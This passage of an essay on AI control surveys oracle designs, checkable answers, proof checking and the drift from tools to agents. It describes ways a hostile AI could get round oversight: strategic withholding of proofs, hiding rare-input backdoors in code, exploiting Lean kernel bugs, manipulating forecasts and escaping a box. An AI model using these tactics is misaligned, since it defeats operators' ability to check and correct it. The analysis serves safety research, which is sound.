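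These were intermediate versions without safety training, and the trend varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish between a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks reward to protect some other goal. A counterfactual oracle needs to value reward for its own sake, since otherwise it could use a published answer to pursue its other goal. Højmark and colleagues regard reward-seeking as a failure of alignment, partly because nothing constrains a reward-seeking model's behaviour when no grader is present. The counterfactual oracle relies on reward-seeking, and most of its answers go to readers ungraded.

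Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence on the other side. They trained small agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of new pairs. But the agents had learned to pursue features of the target, and shape usually affected their choices more than colour. When Brown and Young retrained them on a second target, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second target lacked.

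*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results, showing that a system can earn close to the highest possible expected reward while pursuing a substitute for the intended goal. In theory, developers can rule this out by minimising the system's shortfall in the worst environment instead of maximising its expected reward. Existing methods helped in simple grid worlds, but they didn't always find the solution that the theory requires.

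The mazes are far removed from a superintelligent AI. o3 is closer, but Højmark and colleagues show only that beliefs about reward can strongly influence a model. The derivation needs a much stronger claim, that reward is the oracle's sole aim. Developers who train an oracle from the beginning might make this more likely, e.g. by including many forecasts that could have influenced people. But if they already have an AI with unknown goals, they can't assume that a new reward will replace those goals.

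By the inclusion rule, the counterfactual reward doesn't improve the worst case, because the AI can still write any message and people will still read most of what it writes. The reward makes this use of the AI safer only if the AI cares about it, so operators who aren't sure it does should combine the reward with a short list of permitted answers.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to avoid the problem during training. In this version of the Scientist AI proposal, training fits the predictor to a fixed set of data and never rewards a prediction for what happens after people use it. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and nothing in training happens to favour them. Those assumptions may not hold in a real system. The proof also doesn't cover misuse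 or honest mistakes, and the stage of the proposal that separates facts from people's claims so far exists only as a list of requirements.

### An AI in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an AI called BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads each of its messages on a screen and types back a reply and a reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. BoMAI chooses its messages only to earn reward within the current episode, so it would gain nothing from a plan to acquire power in the outside world, because the episode's rewards are final by the time the operator can leave.

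This design can handle questions that a counterfactual oracle can't, because an operator can reward a good argument or a promising research plan without waiting for a measurable outcome. However, the AI has good reason to influence the operator inside the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to be convincing, and that being correct earns it reward only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer.

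They don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, and suggest that people who discover a faulty answer could use a later episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That seems reasonable for a mathematical argument, but it is less reassuring when the faulty answer is a convincing reactor design, which could kill people even if the AI had no ambitions outside the room.

A subtler problem is that the AI might misunderstand what its reward is. The computer stores the operator's reward as a number in memory, and the AI might conclude that its reward is whatever number the memory eventually contains. It might then try to trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that would change the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits this belief as well as the correct one.

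Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Tracking the outside world as well should take more memory, which would count against the mistaken belief. They prove that, if this assumption is right, a strong enough preference for small models makes it very likely that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless models. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes or provide any protection before then. Nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. BoMAI also pursues its reward by design, whereas a trained neural network might not.

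### Scoring forecasts that people read

The counterfactual oracle helps little when people want to know what will happen after they read the forecast. Several researchers have looked for scoring rules that would keep such forecasts honest, assuming the forecaster tries to maximize its score.

Ordinary proper rules can reward a forecaster for lying when its forecasts guide a decision. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a decision-maker chooses whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. Suppose a doctor must choose between a treatment that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the doctor chooses the better treatment and the forecaster's average squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the better treatment works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses the worse one, whose results are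 easier to predict, and the error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the doctor never tries the better treatment.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a broad class of ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and offer two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the patient does, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. The other is to subtract the part of the error that no forecaster could have avoided, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards predictable outcomes. This requires the operators to see at least two outcomes for each action people take after the forecast.

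In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two or more forecasters compete, and whatever one gains the others lose. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering people towards an easy question, because the question is just as easy for its rivals. The method worked in a toy environment. With superintelligent forecasters, it would also depend on them not colluding, and Bostrom and Drexler disagree about whether they would.

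Yes-or-no forecasts are easier to handle. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in one model of such forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if a forecast's influence has a known limit, some rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as the operators like to one that comes true. But the penalties under such a rule vary enormously, so an AI might learn to be precise about probabilities near two thirds and careless about those near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee this degree of accuracy.

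Even a self-consistent forecast can leave the AI with a choice, as it did for the bank. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that figure true. Whichever number the oracle picked, it would be making a decision about her company. Heitzig would instead have it report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. The set is roughly the smallest one that stays correct whichever part of it the founder believes. In simple cases, the rule gives a range from the probability of success without any forecast up to a value that confirms itself. The founder may find that range too wide to act on, and the oracle still has to estimate honestly how she and her investors would react to each possible answer.

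## Asking only questions whose answers can be checked

A counterfactual oracle gives trustworthy answers only if it pursues its reward. Operators don't need to assume this if they get a *checkable answer*, one whose correctness people can test without trusting the system that gave it.

### Hard to find, easy to check

In 1644, Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was a prime number. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it wasn't, but his method didn't reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole finally found them in 1903:

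$$147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721\times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Cole reportedly spent his Sundays for three years on the search. Checking his answer takes 108 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a patient person could do in an afternoon.

As a number gets larger, finding its prime factors becomes harder relative to checking them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Much of the internet's encryption relies on this difficulty.

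Factoring also suits an untrusted AI because the AI can't hide a message in its choice of answer. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, and fast tests can confirm that a factor is prime. If the operators ask for the factors in increasing order, there is exactly one correct answer.

Proofs are also harder to find than to check. In a *formal proof*, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, "84 is a multiple of 3" follows from "every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 3" and "84 is a multiple of 6". A program can check this step by comparing the forms of the three lines, without using any facts about numbers. If there were ten possible steps at every point, someone looking for a 50-step proof would face 10⁵⁰ candidates, but the program would need only 50 checks to confirm the right one.

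Unlike a factorisation, though, a proof still leaves the AI a choice, since most theorems have many proofs.

### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

One design removes this choice by hiding the proof from everyone. The design appears at the end of an imagined argument between Alice, who thinks an AI that only answers questions must be fairly safe, and Bob, who speaks for MIRI and doubts it.

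Alice puts her AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob points out that the currents in its circuits also produce radio waves. She runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She then limits its answers to a few bits and controls their timing. When Bob asks what use so few bits would be, Alice suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI. He replies that an AI with the wrong goals could choose the policy that helps some future hostile AI.

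In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and write it in the language of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a set of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. The AI looks for a proof and passes it to a checking program. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and that digit is the only thing that leaves the box. Thermite then destroys the program.

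Bob accepts that this might be safe, but he thinks it's useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says researchers at MIRI almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. If Alice's box had always been available, he guesses, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by only a week or a month.

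Alice could also let the AI suggest the theorems. Bob objects that it might then propose a whole framework for designing AIs, with a trap in it. The proofs could all be valid, because the trap would be in the choice of theorems.

The challenge in the dialogue is therefore to name a theorem that people can already state and for which a yes-or-no answer alone would greatly reduce the danger from AI. Some modest candidates come from software security. If engineers have written a program and can state precisely what it must never do, a reliable "yes" is enough for them to use it, even without seeing the proof. This would be valuable, but it's far from what Bob is asking for.

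### What the AI can still do by staying silent

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only valid proofs. With a sound checker, an output of 1 means that the theorem has a proof, even if the AI is deceptive. An output of 0 could mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it.

Suppose a bank must choose between two encryption programs, A and B, and asks an AI whether each one resists a certain attack. Both do, and the AI can prove it, but it submits only the proof for B, so the bank installs B. B does resist the attack, but the AI may have favoured it because of a weakness that the theorem doesn't cover. If the AI can prove *k* theorems, it can choose which proofs to submit in 2*ᵏ* ways, as many as if it could freely choose the answers to *k* yes-or-no questions.

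The operators could include some theorems they have already proved. If the AI fails to prove one of those, it is either weaker than they thought or holding back. But a superintelligent AI might guess which theorems people can prove and withhold proofs only of the others.

Users could also ask the AI to prove either a statement or its negation. This works well for questions such as "Does this number have a factor below one million?", because a proof exists either way and a capable AI should be able to find it, so a failure to give one would look suspicious. The same failure would not look suspicious for a statement like the Riemann hypothesis, because the axioms might not settle it.

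### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

A "no" is often much harder to confirm than a "yes". Suppose a delivery company asks the AI whether a van can visit 50 towns and return to its starting point in under 1,000 kilometres. If the answer is yes, the AI can supply the route, and anyone can add up the distances. If the answer is no, the obvious way to confirm it is to examine every possible route, of which there are about 3 × 10⁶².

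This question belongs to *NP*, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short piece of evidence lets a computer confirm a "yes" quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Another example is whether a theorem has a proof within a given number of lines, where the proof is the evidence.

An *interactive proof* replaces the single piece of evidence with a conversation between a checker and a prover it doesn't trust. Suppose the prover claims that two diagrams show different networks rather than the same network drawn in two ways. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one diagram, redraws it with the points shuffled and asks which of the two it came from. A powerful prover can always tell if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, because the redrawn diagram could equally have come from either. The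 chance that a false claim survives 20 rounds is about one in a million.

The checker becomes convinced that the networks differ, without ever seeing a complete argument, because the prover keeps correctly answering questions it couldn't reliably answer if they were the same. This works only if the checker keeps its coin tosses secret from the prover.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the broad class of questions that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe. This class includes many questions about whether a player can force a win in a board game, extended to boards of any size. A written strategy would have to cover every possible reply. With 30 replies to each of 20 moves, that makes about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines of play, too many to check one by one.

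The method behind Shamir's result turns the question into a claim about an enormous sum, and the checker tests that claim without adding up the terms. For a small example, let *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*. When *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the four possible values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, which total 9. Suppose the prover claims that the total is 10.

The checker asks for the formula that results from adding up over *y* alone:

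$$h(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)=7x+1$$

The true formula gives *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 9, so the prover must support its claim with a false formula, such as 8*x* + 1, which gives 10. The checker then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 and compares the two formulas there. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the checker has at most a 1 in 101 chance of missing the lie. A sum over 50 such variables has about 10¹⁵ terms, but the checker can handle one variable per round and compute *g* at a single point at the end.

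A 2022 proposal uses a contained AI as the prover. As with Alice's box, only the checker's verdict gets out. According to the proposal, people could still extract whole designs. They would write a mathematical specification for, say, a computer chip and ask whether any design shorter than *n* bits meets it. Once they knew the shortest length, they would ask whether some design of that length begins with a 0, and so on for each bit.

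This resembles getting a program out of an oracle one digit at a time, except that the AI cannot choose which design people get. The questions lead to the shortest design that meets the specification or, if several have the same length, the one that comes first in a fixed order. NP-type evidence can confirm each "yes", and an interactive proof can confirm each "no".

A commenter doubted that the proposal was useful, because someone could specify a nanotechnology system and learn from a verdict of 1 that it was possible, but still not know how to build it. The author replied that this applied only to the simpler version, and that the interactive one let people recover the design. That answers the objection if people can write the specification. The author wasn't sure they could do this for nanotechnology, and acknowledged that the questions that matter most for alignment have no mathematical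 definition.

The author also called strategic silence a potentially fatal obstacle. By choosing when to refuse to continue, an AI could push people towards a different question and, over many questions, towards a plan that suits it. The operators could decide the whole sequence of questions in advance, including how each reply affects the next one, but they would already need most of a plan. They could also stop using an AI that seemed to be holding back, if they could tell which questions it should be able to answer.

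An AI's lack of choice also doesn't make a design safe. If people ask for the shortest program that scores well on a test, that program may exploit a loophole that nobody deliberately put there.

### Asking for a program instead of an answer

Proofs about programs are a natural use of these ideas because engineers can state many of their requirements precisely. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and an AI replaces this with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The two agree when *n* is 0. If they agree for some *n*, then adding the next number gives

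$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}+(n+1)=\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

which is the formula's value for *n* + 1. The two programs therefore agree for every *n*, including values that nobody will ever test.

The proof is valid for ideal numbers, but not for a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits, which starts again from zero when a value reaches 4,294,967,296. For *n* = 65,536, the original program gives the correct total of 2,147,516,416. The new one first multiplies 65,536 by 65,537, which exceeds the limit, and ends up with 32,768. An honest programmer could easily make this mistake, and a hostile AI could make it on purpose.

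Barstad thinks proofs that a rewritten program behaves the same as the original are fairly tractable. A single input on which the two programs differ would refute such a proof, and he would take that as a reason to distrust the proof system and whoever made it, as well as the proof.

In the second dialogue of his series, he proposes that people ask an untrusted AI more generally for programs of this checkable kind, which he calls *specialised, transparent, verifiable programs*. A specialised program handles a narrow range of tasks. A transparent one is no harder to understand than it needs to be, and has separate parts that people can examine one at a time. A verifiable one can be checked by formal proof or by tests against examples and real data, so a program can be more or less verifiable.

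Barstad's first example is chess. A player could ask the AI for a good move and an explanation of why it's good. Barstad would instead ask for a program that searches for good moves. People could read the program, play it against other chess programs and try it on thousands of positions the AI had never seen. The AI also couldn't tailor its argument to the player's current game. If it recommended moves directly, it could give sound advice for years and then recommend a bad move in a game that mattered.

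Barstad acknowledges that the real world is much messier than a chessboard. He hopes to extend the method to harder tasks, including writing programs that predict how people would judge an argument, but he thinks it's plausible that people couldn't verify such programs well enough. He considers it an open question how much a program can do while remaining narrow and transparent.

### Hidden behaviour

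The friend also worries that an AI could write a program that passes every test but misbehaves on some rare occasion. Testing alone is a weak defence because, if the program takes a 64-bit number as input, the AI could make it fail on just one of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years.

Barstad proposes making special cases easy to notice. If a calculator had a separate circuit for adding 237 and 418, people would want to know why. An exception is harder to hide in a program that uses the same few rules for every input, so he would have other programs look for ways to simplify the code. They could also look for small changes to the code that affect only a few inputs. For example, if deleting one line changes the program's behavior only on 29 February, someone should examine that line.

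He would also have different programs write code from the same description and compare the results. Another program could turn the code back into a description, and people could check whether the meaning had changed after several rounds. Each comparison might expose hidden behaviour, but Barstad doesn't claim that together they would guarantee there is none.

He argues that an AI that fails to produce very clear programs should arouse suspicion, since a superintelligent system ought to be much better at this than people are. But it is hard to know how clear a program could have been. An honest AI will look suspicious if a task really does need ten thousand obscure lines, and people may not know when a hundred would have been enough.

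A proof about every possible input deals with hidden behaviour much better, because it includes the rare cases. But it covers only the properties stated in the specification.

### Stating the right specification

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of names, along with a proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The company also needs to require that the output contain the same names as the input. People rarely forget this for sorting, but they can easily miss a similar requirement in a program that has hundreds.

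In a comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, John Maxwell liked the idea of machine-checkable proofs but wasn't sure how useful they would be. He quoted the view that finding the right specification is one of the biggest challenges in the field, and thought this task would be harder to hand over to an unfriendly AI. The checker can reject a bad proof that the company's requirement is met, but it can't detect a requirement the company forgot. If the AI also writes the specification, it can leave out a requirement deliberately.

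A recent case shows how these gaps arise. Programmers wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, in Lean, a language in which people can also write formal proofs that a computer checks. They used Lean to prove properties of the program's code for every possible input. *Who watches the watchers* describes what happened when a tool fed the program many malformed files. An archive file that listed an absurd file size could crash the program, because nobody had specified how the code that reads archives should handle one. A crafted file of only 156 bytes could also corrupt memory through a flaw in Lean's *runtime*, the software that runs Lean programs. Neither bug contradicted a proof, since both lay outside what the proofs covered.

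The problem is much worse for an AI's goals. Engineers can say exactly what it means to recover a compressed file, but nobody can yet write a theorem that means "this AI is safe". An AI could give a flawless proof of a similar statement, and people would still have to judge whether it was the statement they wanted.

### Research mathematics in 2026

AI systems can now produce proofs of research-level mathematics, which makes the practical value of checking much easier to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research problems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five of the attempts were probably right, but one it had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

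By August, OpenAI could supply machine-checked proofs as well. It released solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete proofs in Lean. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always behave well. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* gives OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. On those figures, the slow work of putting the solution into a form a computer can check, and then checking it, took only about a fifth as long as finding it.

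On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI was right to do so. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one argument that the other two depended on, and it revised 14 more. Three out of 722 is a small share, but it includes only fatal errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and worried mainly about those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked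 through 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

The release also illustrates the problem of silence. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the ones the model had failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether an important problem is missing because the model failed to solve it or because the model was never given it. Even with the list, they couldn't distinguish a failure from a solution the model had withheld, although there is no sign that this model withheld anything.

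Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians were right, the setup was closer to what worried Bob than to Alice's box, where people choose every theorem beforehand.

A checked theorem can also come with an unchecked explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a deliberately faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw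 only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier-Stokes work. One bound stated in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker, and relies on a different calculation. They say the Lean proof can't be used to confirm the paper, but they don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

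This mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the AI's explanation, because a hostile AI could attach a misleading explanation to a true theorem. It wouldn't affect users of a provability oracle, who see only the verdict.

OpenAI made more claims on 26 October. It announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It also said that its model had proved part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous problem in mathematical physics. But it kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it, so nobody else could check whether it was correct.

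### Flaws in proof checkers

Everything so far depends on the checker. In Lean, checking depends mostly on the *kernel*, a relatively small program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. Its size makes it possible for people to study it closely, but it can still have bugs.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from an AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even, and triple it and add one when it's odd. The disproof passed only because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could "prove" any theorem. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

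Lean users can guard against such bugs by running the proof through a second, independently written checker. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Kumar's proof also got past Nanoda, the independent checker that Lean's developers recommend. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Kumar had combined the kernel bug with a different one in Nanoda.

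Two independent proof checkers would rarely miss the same accidental error, but an AI that finds a bug in each can write one proof that exploits both.

Kumar's was one of several cases that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug a few days earlier with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one didn't affect the recommended way of checking suspicious proofs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in how it handled pieces of text, not in the kernel. Current AI models can evidently help find such flaws, which helps developers fix them but suggests that a superintelligent AI might find many more.

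The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that need the strictest checks. A Lean file can contain programs that run while the computer builds the proof, so a malicious file might take over the machine before the checking begins. In the strictest procedure, people write the theorem themselves on a trusted machine. A tool then builds the AI's proof in an isolated environment, converts it to plain data and checks the data outside that environment with one or more kernels. The tool also confirms that the AI has proved the theorem people wrote and not a similar-looking one.

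The users must still trust the isolation, the tool, the logic and at least one of the checkers, and they must have written the theorem correctly. To make the checkers easier to trust, *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents an independent version of the kernel, written in Lean itself so that people can try to prove that it works. A hostile AI would look for bugs where the developers never thought to test, which is where, according to the paper, bugs of this kind tend to occur.

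For an untrusted superintelligence, the best proof checker would probably be much simpler than Lean and unable to run programs supplied by the prover. Proofs would be longer and less convenient, but that matters little if nobody is going to read them.

### Is checking easier than finding outside mathematics?

Most of what people want from a superintelligent AI can't come with a formal proof. They might ask it for a vaccine, a safer reactor or a way to align its successors. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how well people could judge such answers.

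In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he thinks checking an answer is much easier than finding one in almost every area of research and development, and that Yudkowsky is overconfident in claiming that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to alignment research.

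Ordinary experience strongly supports Christiano's view. Engineers can measure the capacity of a battery they couldn't have invented, doctors can run a trial of a drug they couldn't have designed, and a mediocre novelist can recognise a great novel.

Yudkowsky doubts that any answer would be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to protect the world. He compares people judging a superintelligence's plan to someone from the Middle Ages looking at the design of an air conditioner. That person could follow every part of the drawing and still not understand why cold air would come out, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

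The alignment researcher John Wentworth has used air conditioners to argue that buyers can miss an easily measured flaw if they don't know to look for it. Many portable models have a single hose, which blows hot air out of the window. Warm air from outside then leaks in to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. A buyer who stands in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and may never notice the problem, but someone who knew about it could measure the temperature at the far end of the room.

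Christiano's examples also mostly involve people who were trying to make things work. Suppose half of the designs engineers submit are sound, and reviewers approve every sound design but catch 99% of the faulty ones. About 99% of the approved designs will then be sound. But if a hostile AI can search through thousands of faulty designs for one that the same reviewers will miss, every design it gets approved could be faulty.

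Alignment methods are also harder to test than drugs. A drug trial shows within a few years whether patients recover, but an alignment method could work on every system that people can safely test and fail on the first one powerful enough to resist correction. Yudkowsky and Christiano have argued about alignment for many years, and other researchers still disagree about who is right. If people can't settle an argument between two humans who are both trying to be honest, they may struggle to judge a persuasive AI.

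Some researchers hope to overcome this limit by training an AI on problems whose answers people can check, then relying on it to be equally honest about problems they can't check. That would work only if training made the AI honest in general. Training might instead produce an AI that answers honestly only when it expects a check.

Some alignment research does allow good checks. If a developer claims that a safety method works and an AI finds an input that defeats it, people can try the input and see the failure for themselves. They don't have to trust the AI or understand how it found the input. But if the AI reports no such input, they learn nothing reliable, just as when it offers no proof of a theorem, because it may be deliberately withholding what it found.

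## What restrictions cost, and whether safe uses can open the way to others

Most of these restrictions also make an AI less useful. An AI that may answer only "yes" or "no" can't design a vaccine, and one that gives only checkable answers is little use to a government that wants advice. Some people conclude that making an AI safer always makes it less useful.

### Do safety and usefulness fall together?

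An answer can help people only by changing what they do or believe. But a hostile AI could use the same influence to do harm. So operators can't remove all of an AI's harmful influence without also removing all of its helpful influence.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky makes an extreme version of this argument, pointing out that a sponge also does nothing dangerous. He thinks proposals to use AI only for a task that seems safe almost always fail, either because the task requires dangerous abilities after all or because it does nothing to stop other developers from causing a catastrophe.

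An AI with no influence is both harmless and useless, but that doesn't mean halving the risk must halve the benefit.

Suppose a delivery company wants a better route through 50 towns. It could ask the AI for a written report, which might also recommend new software, suppliers and staff. Or it could allow only a list of the numbers 1 to 50 in some order, and use a short program to check that each town appears once and that the route is shorter than the current one. If the report would save £1 million a year and the route alone would save £900,000, the restriction costs a tenth of the benefit. But it stops the AI from arguing with anyone, recommending a compromised supplier or slipping in code. The AI can still choose among the many routes that pass the check, but it would struggle to do much harm that way.

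The restriction works well here because most of the benefit comes from a small part of the answer that the company can describe exactly, while most of the danger comes from the rest. It would work badly for someone negotiating a peace treaty, who would need help with persuasion and judgement.

*AGI Ruin* is pessimistic about finding a suitable task that would also make the world safe. But *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes a sceptic who would happily switch to a superhuman theorem-prover if a machine-readable proof were enough to save the world, because such a system seems much easier to build safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether any important enough problem is like the delivery route.

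### Why people might prefer agents anyway

Even a restriction that gives up only a tenth of the benefit may not last if competitors don't accept it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will come to prefer AIs that act over tool AIs, which only supply information for people to act on. He gives an economic argument and an argument about intelligence.

Gwern's economic argument starts from the premise that people want results. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive than get good directions. The next premise is that people slow the process down. Suppose an AI takes 60 minutes to design a circuit and an engineer takes 30 minutes to review it. If a new AI needs only one minute, the total falls from 90 minutes to 31. The AI is 60 times faster, but the whole process is less than three times faster. Skipping the review would now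 save 97% of the total time, up from a third with the old AI.

Gwern also expects human review to become less valuable as AIs improve. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, he says, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square. This is a good reason to drop a human reviewer who only corrects honest errors, but a weaker one when the reviewer is also there to catch sabotage, which chess programs don't attempt.

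On intelligence, Gwern argues that an AI that can act will also give better answers, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a metal part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Finding that limit to within about a degree would take around a thousand tests at randomly chosen temperatures, but only ten if each test is at the middle of the remaining range. Gwern's own examples include AlphaGo, which began by learning to predict human Go moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

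He adds a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer. He notes that the agent would need enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. This is the inclusion rule applied to benefits. Giving an AI more options can't reduce the greatest benefit it could bring its users, but it can't reduce the greatest harm it could do them either. The proof therefore gives the operators of an untrusted AI no reason to let it act.

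The argument about intelligence also relies on a very broad idea of action. For Gwern, an AI acts when it decides which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to run. Only the experiment requires influence outside the box. A contained oracle could spend longer on hard questions without gaining any power over people, so developers could keep some of the benefits of agency without giving the AI internet access. Gwern doubts that there is a sharp boundary between acting inside the box and influencing the world outside it. Google Maps only gives directions, but drivers follow them, which changes the traffic that Google Maps then measures.

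*Tools want to become agents* offers a separate argument, which it describes as somewhat weaker. If people ask a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. People could reject that plan, but they would know they were giving up a better one.

Gwern concludes that anyone who relies on tools will face competitors whose AIs act faster and think better. He accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing at once could slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

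### From chatbots to agents

Commercial AI has moved in the direction Gwern predicted. In June 2020, OpenAI began letting outside developers use its language model GPT-3, and within weeks someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work on its own. ChatGPT couldn't browse the web when OpenAI released it in November 2022, but in March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let it browse and run code. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which could fill in forms and order groceries, and added an agent to ChatGPT itself that July, less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

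*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing that AI is dangerous, but the companies' products support their claim about this trend.

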